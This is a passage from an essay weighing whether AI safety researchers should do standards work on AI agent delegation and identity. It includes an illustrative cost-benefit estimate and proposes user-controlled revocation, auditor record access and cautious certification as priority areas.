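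Cihon pointed out another route that takes less effort. Researchers already write software packages and benchmarks as part of their normal work, and some of these become industry standards on their own, though they are harder to enforce. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that government bodies set up to test advanced AI could also do standards work. Their staff have relevant expertise, and governments can pay them to attend for years. Safety researchers' time is best spent on clauses that neither vendors nor governments are likely to write.

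### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows which of the four premises matters most. The figures are invented for illustration, except the cost, which is close to the full-time budget for one engineer. Suppose a researcher spends a year on one clause, such as a rule that a token obtained by exchange may not outlast the original token.

- The year costs $200,000.
- There is a 15% chance that the final text is better because of the researcher. This allows for the chance that vendors would have written the clause anyway.
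- If the text is better, there is a 40% chance that large services implement it.
- If they do, it prevents $20 million of damage, for instance 100,000 unwanted bookings at $200 each.

The expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.40 × $20 million, or $1.2 million, which is six times the cost. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $300,000 | 12 down to 4 |
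| Chance of changing the clause | 5% | 30% | 2 up to 12 |
| Chance of adoption | 20% | 60% | 3 up to 9 |
| Damage prevented | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.3 up to 300 |

The result depends most on the size of the benefit. None of the other three inputs would cause a loss on its own, but all three at their worst would return only 67 cents per dollar. With the other inputs unchanged, the clause has to prevent about $3.3 million of damage to break even.

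Someone might get the $1 billion figure by supposing that the clause lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The Hugging Face case gives little reason to believe that estimate for a clause about token lifetimes, even though the estimate will appeal to people who are mainly worried about catastrophes. The agents in that incident did not get their access through delegation, so a cap on delegated tokens would have been irrelevant.

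It is also not enough for a safety researcher's standards work to pay for itself. Suppose the researcher could instead spend the year on methods for controlling misaligned agents, and would lower the chance of that disaster by one in a million. That would be worth $10 million, about eight times the value of the standards work. Both numbers are guesses, and more optimistic guesses about standards could easily reverse the comparison. But salary is clearly the wrong measure of what is given up when someone with a promising research programme does standards work instead. It is closer to the right measure for a security engineer or a lawyer who wants to work on AI safety and has no such programme, and they would probably be better at standards work.

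### Where an outsider adds most

Three areas combine a real safety benefit with weak commercial interest.

One feature safety researchers could propose is revocation that the user controls. A person who wants to stop an agent usually has to go through the company that runs it or through each service it uses. South and colleagues describe User-Managed Access, an existing OAuth extension that lets someone set rules in one place for resources held by many services, and suggest treating a person's agents the same way. The traveller could then open one page, see both the trip agent and the hotel agent, and revoke either one's access without that agent's cooperation. A researcher could propose that every delegated credential MUST include an address where the user can revoke it. Companies would have mixed feelings about a page that makes leaving so easy, so it is unlikely to appear unless someone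 asks for it.

Safety researchers could also help define auditors' access to agent records. Chan and colleagues' paper on IDs distinguishes parties who receive an agent's ID while dealing with it from those, such as auditors and regulators, who get it later through records. It also suggests that some details, such as the user's identity, may be suitable only for government authorities. The IETF's AUDIT proposal leaves such choices to operators and lawmakers. Someone who has investigated AI incidents could specify which records an outside investigator needs and how far back they should go. A privacy advocate would want to help write the same text to specify what the investigator may not see.

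The third is certification, where safety researchers have knowledge that identity engineers mostly lack. A proposed W3C group plans to work on trust levels for agents, and services may drop their other precautions for an agent with a high trust level. Chan and colleagues warn in the infrastructure paper that a certificate should claim only what current science can establish, and that it may be difficult to say whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. They cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Professional evaluators of AI models are well placed to object when a certificate claims more than tests can show.

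By contrast, safety researchers can leave signatures, agent discovery and message formats to the vendors, who have every reason to get them working.

### When to stop

Standards work is easy to continue out of habit, since there is always another draft and another meeting. A researcher can guard against this by writing down, before joining the mailing list, which clause they want in the standard and when they would quit.

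The clearest reason for a safety researcher to leave a standards group is that a vendor's engineer has proposed the clause the researcher wants and is defending it competently. Another is that the group has considered the researcher's objection, answered it, and closed the issue. An appeal would then need a new argument, and repeating the old one would use up goodwill that the next safety researcher will need. If nobody who builds agents or services has agreed to implement the clause after a year, adoption is unlikely even if the clause stays in the standard. It also makes sense to stop if products have moved to a protocol that does not use the standard.

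Once a draft includes a requirement that researchers campaigned for, keeping it there takes less time than the campaign did. Later versions can weaken a MUST to a SHOULD without much notice, so someone should spend a few hours comparing each new draft with the last until publication.

On these terms, five people working half-time would use about a quarter of 1% of the field's staff time and could comfortably cover the three areas above. Fifty would be hard to justify, because only a limited number of clauses matter to safety and are ones that vendors will not write themselves. The extra people would mostly be reading drafts about message formats.
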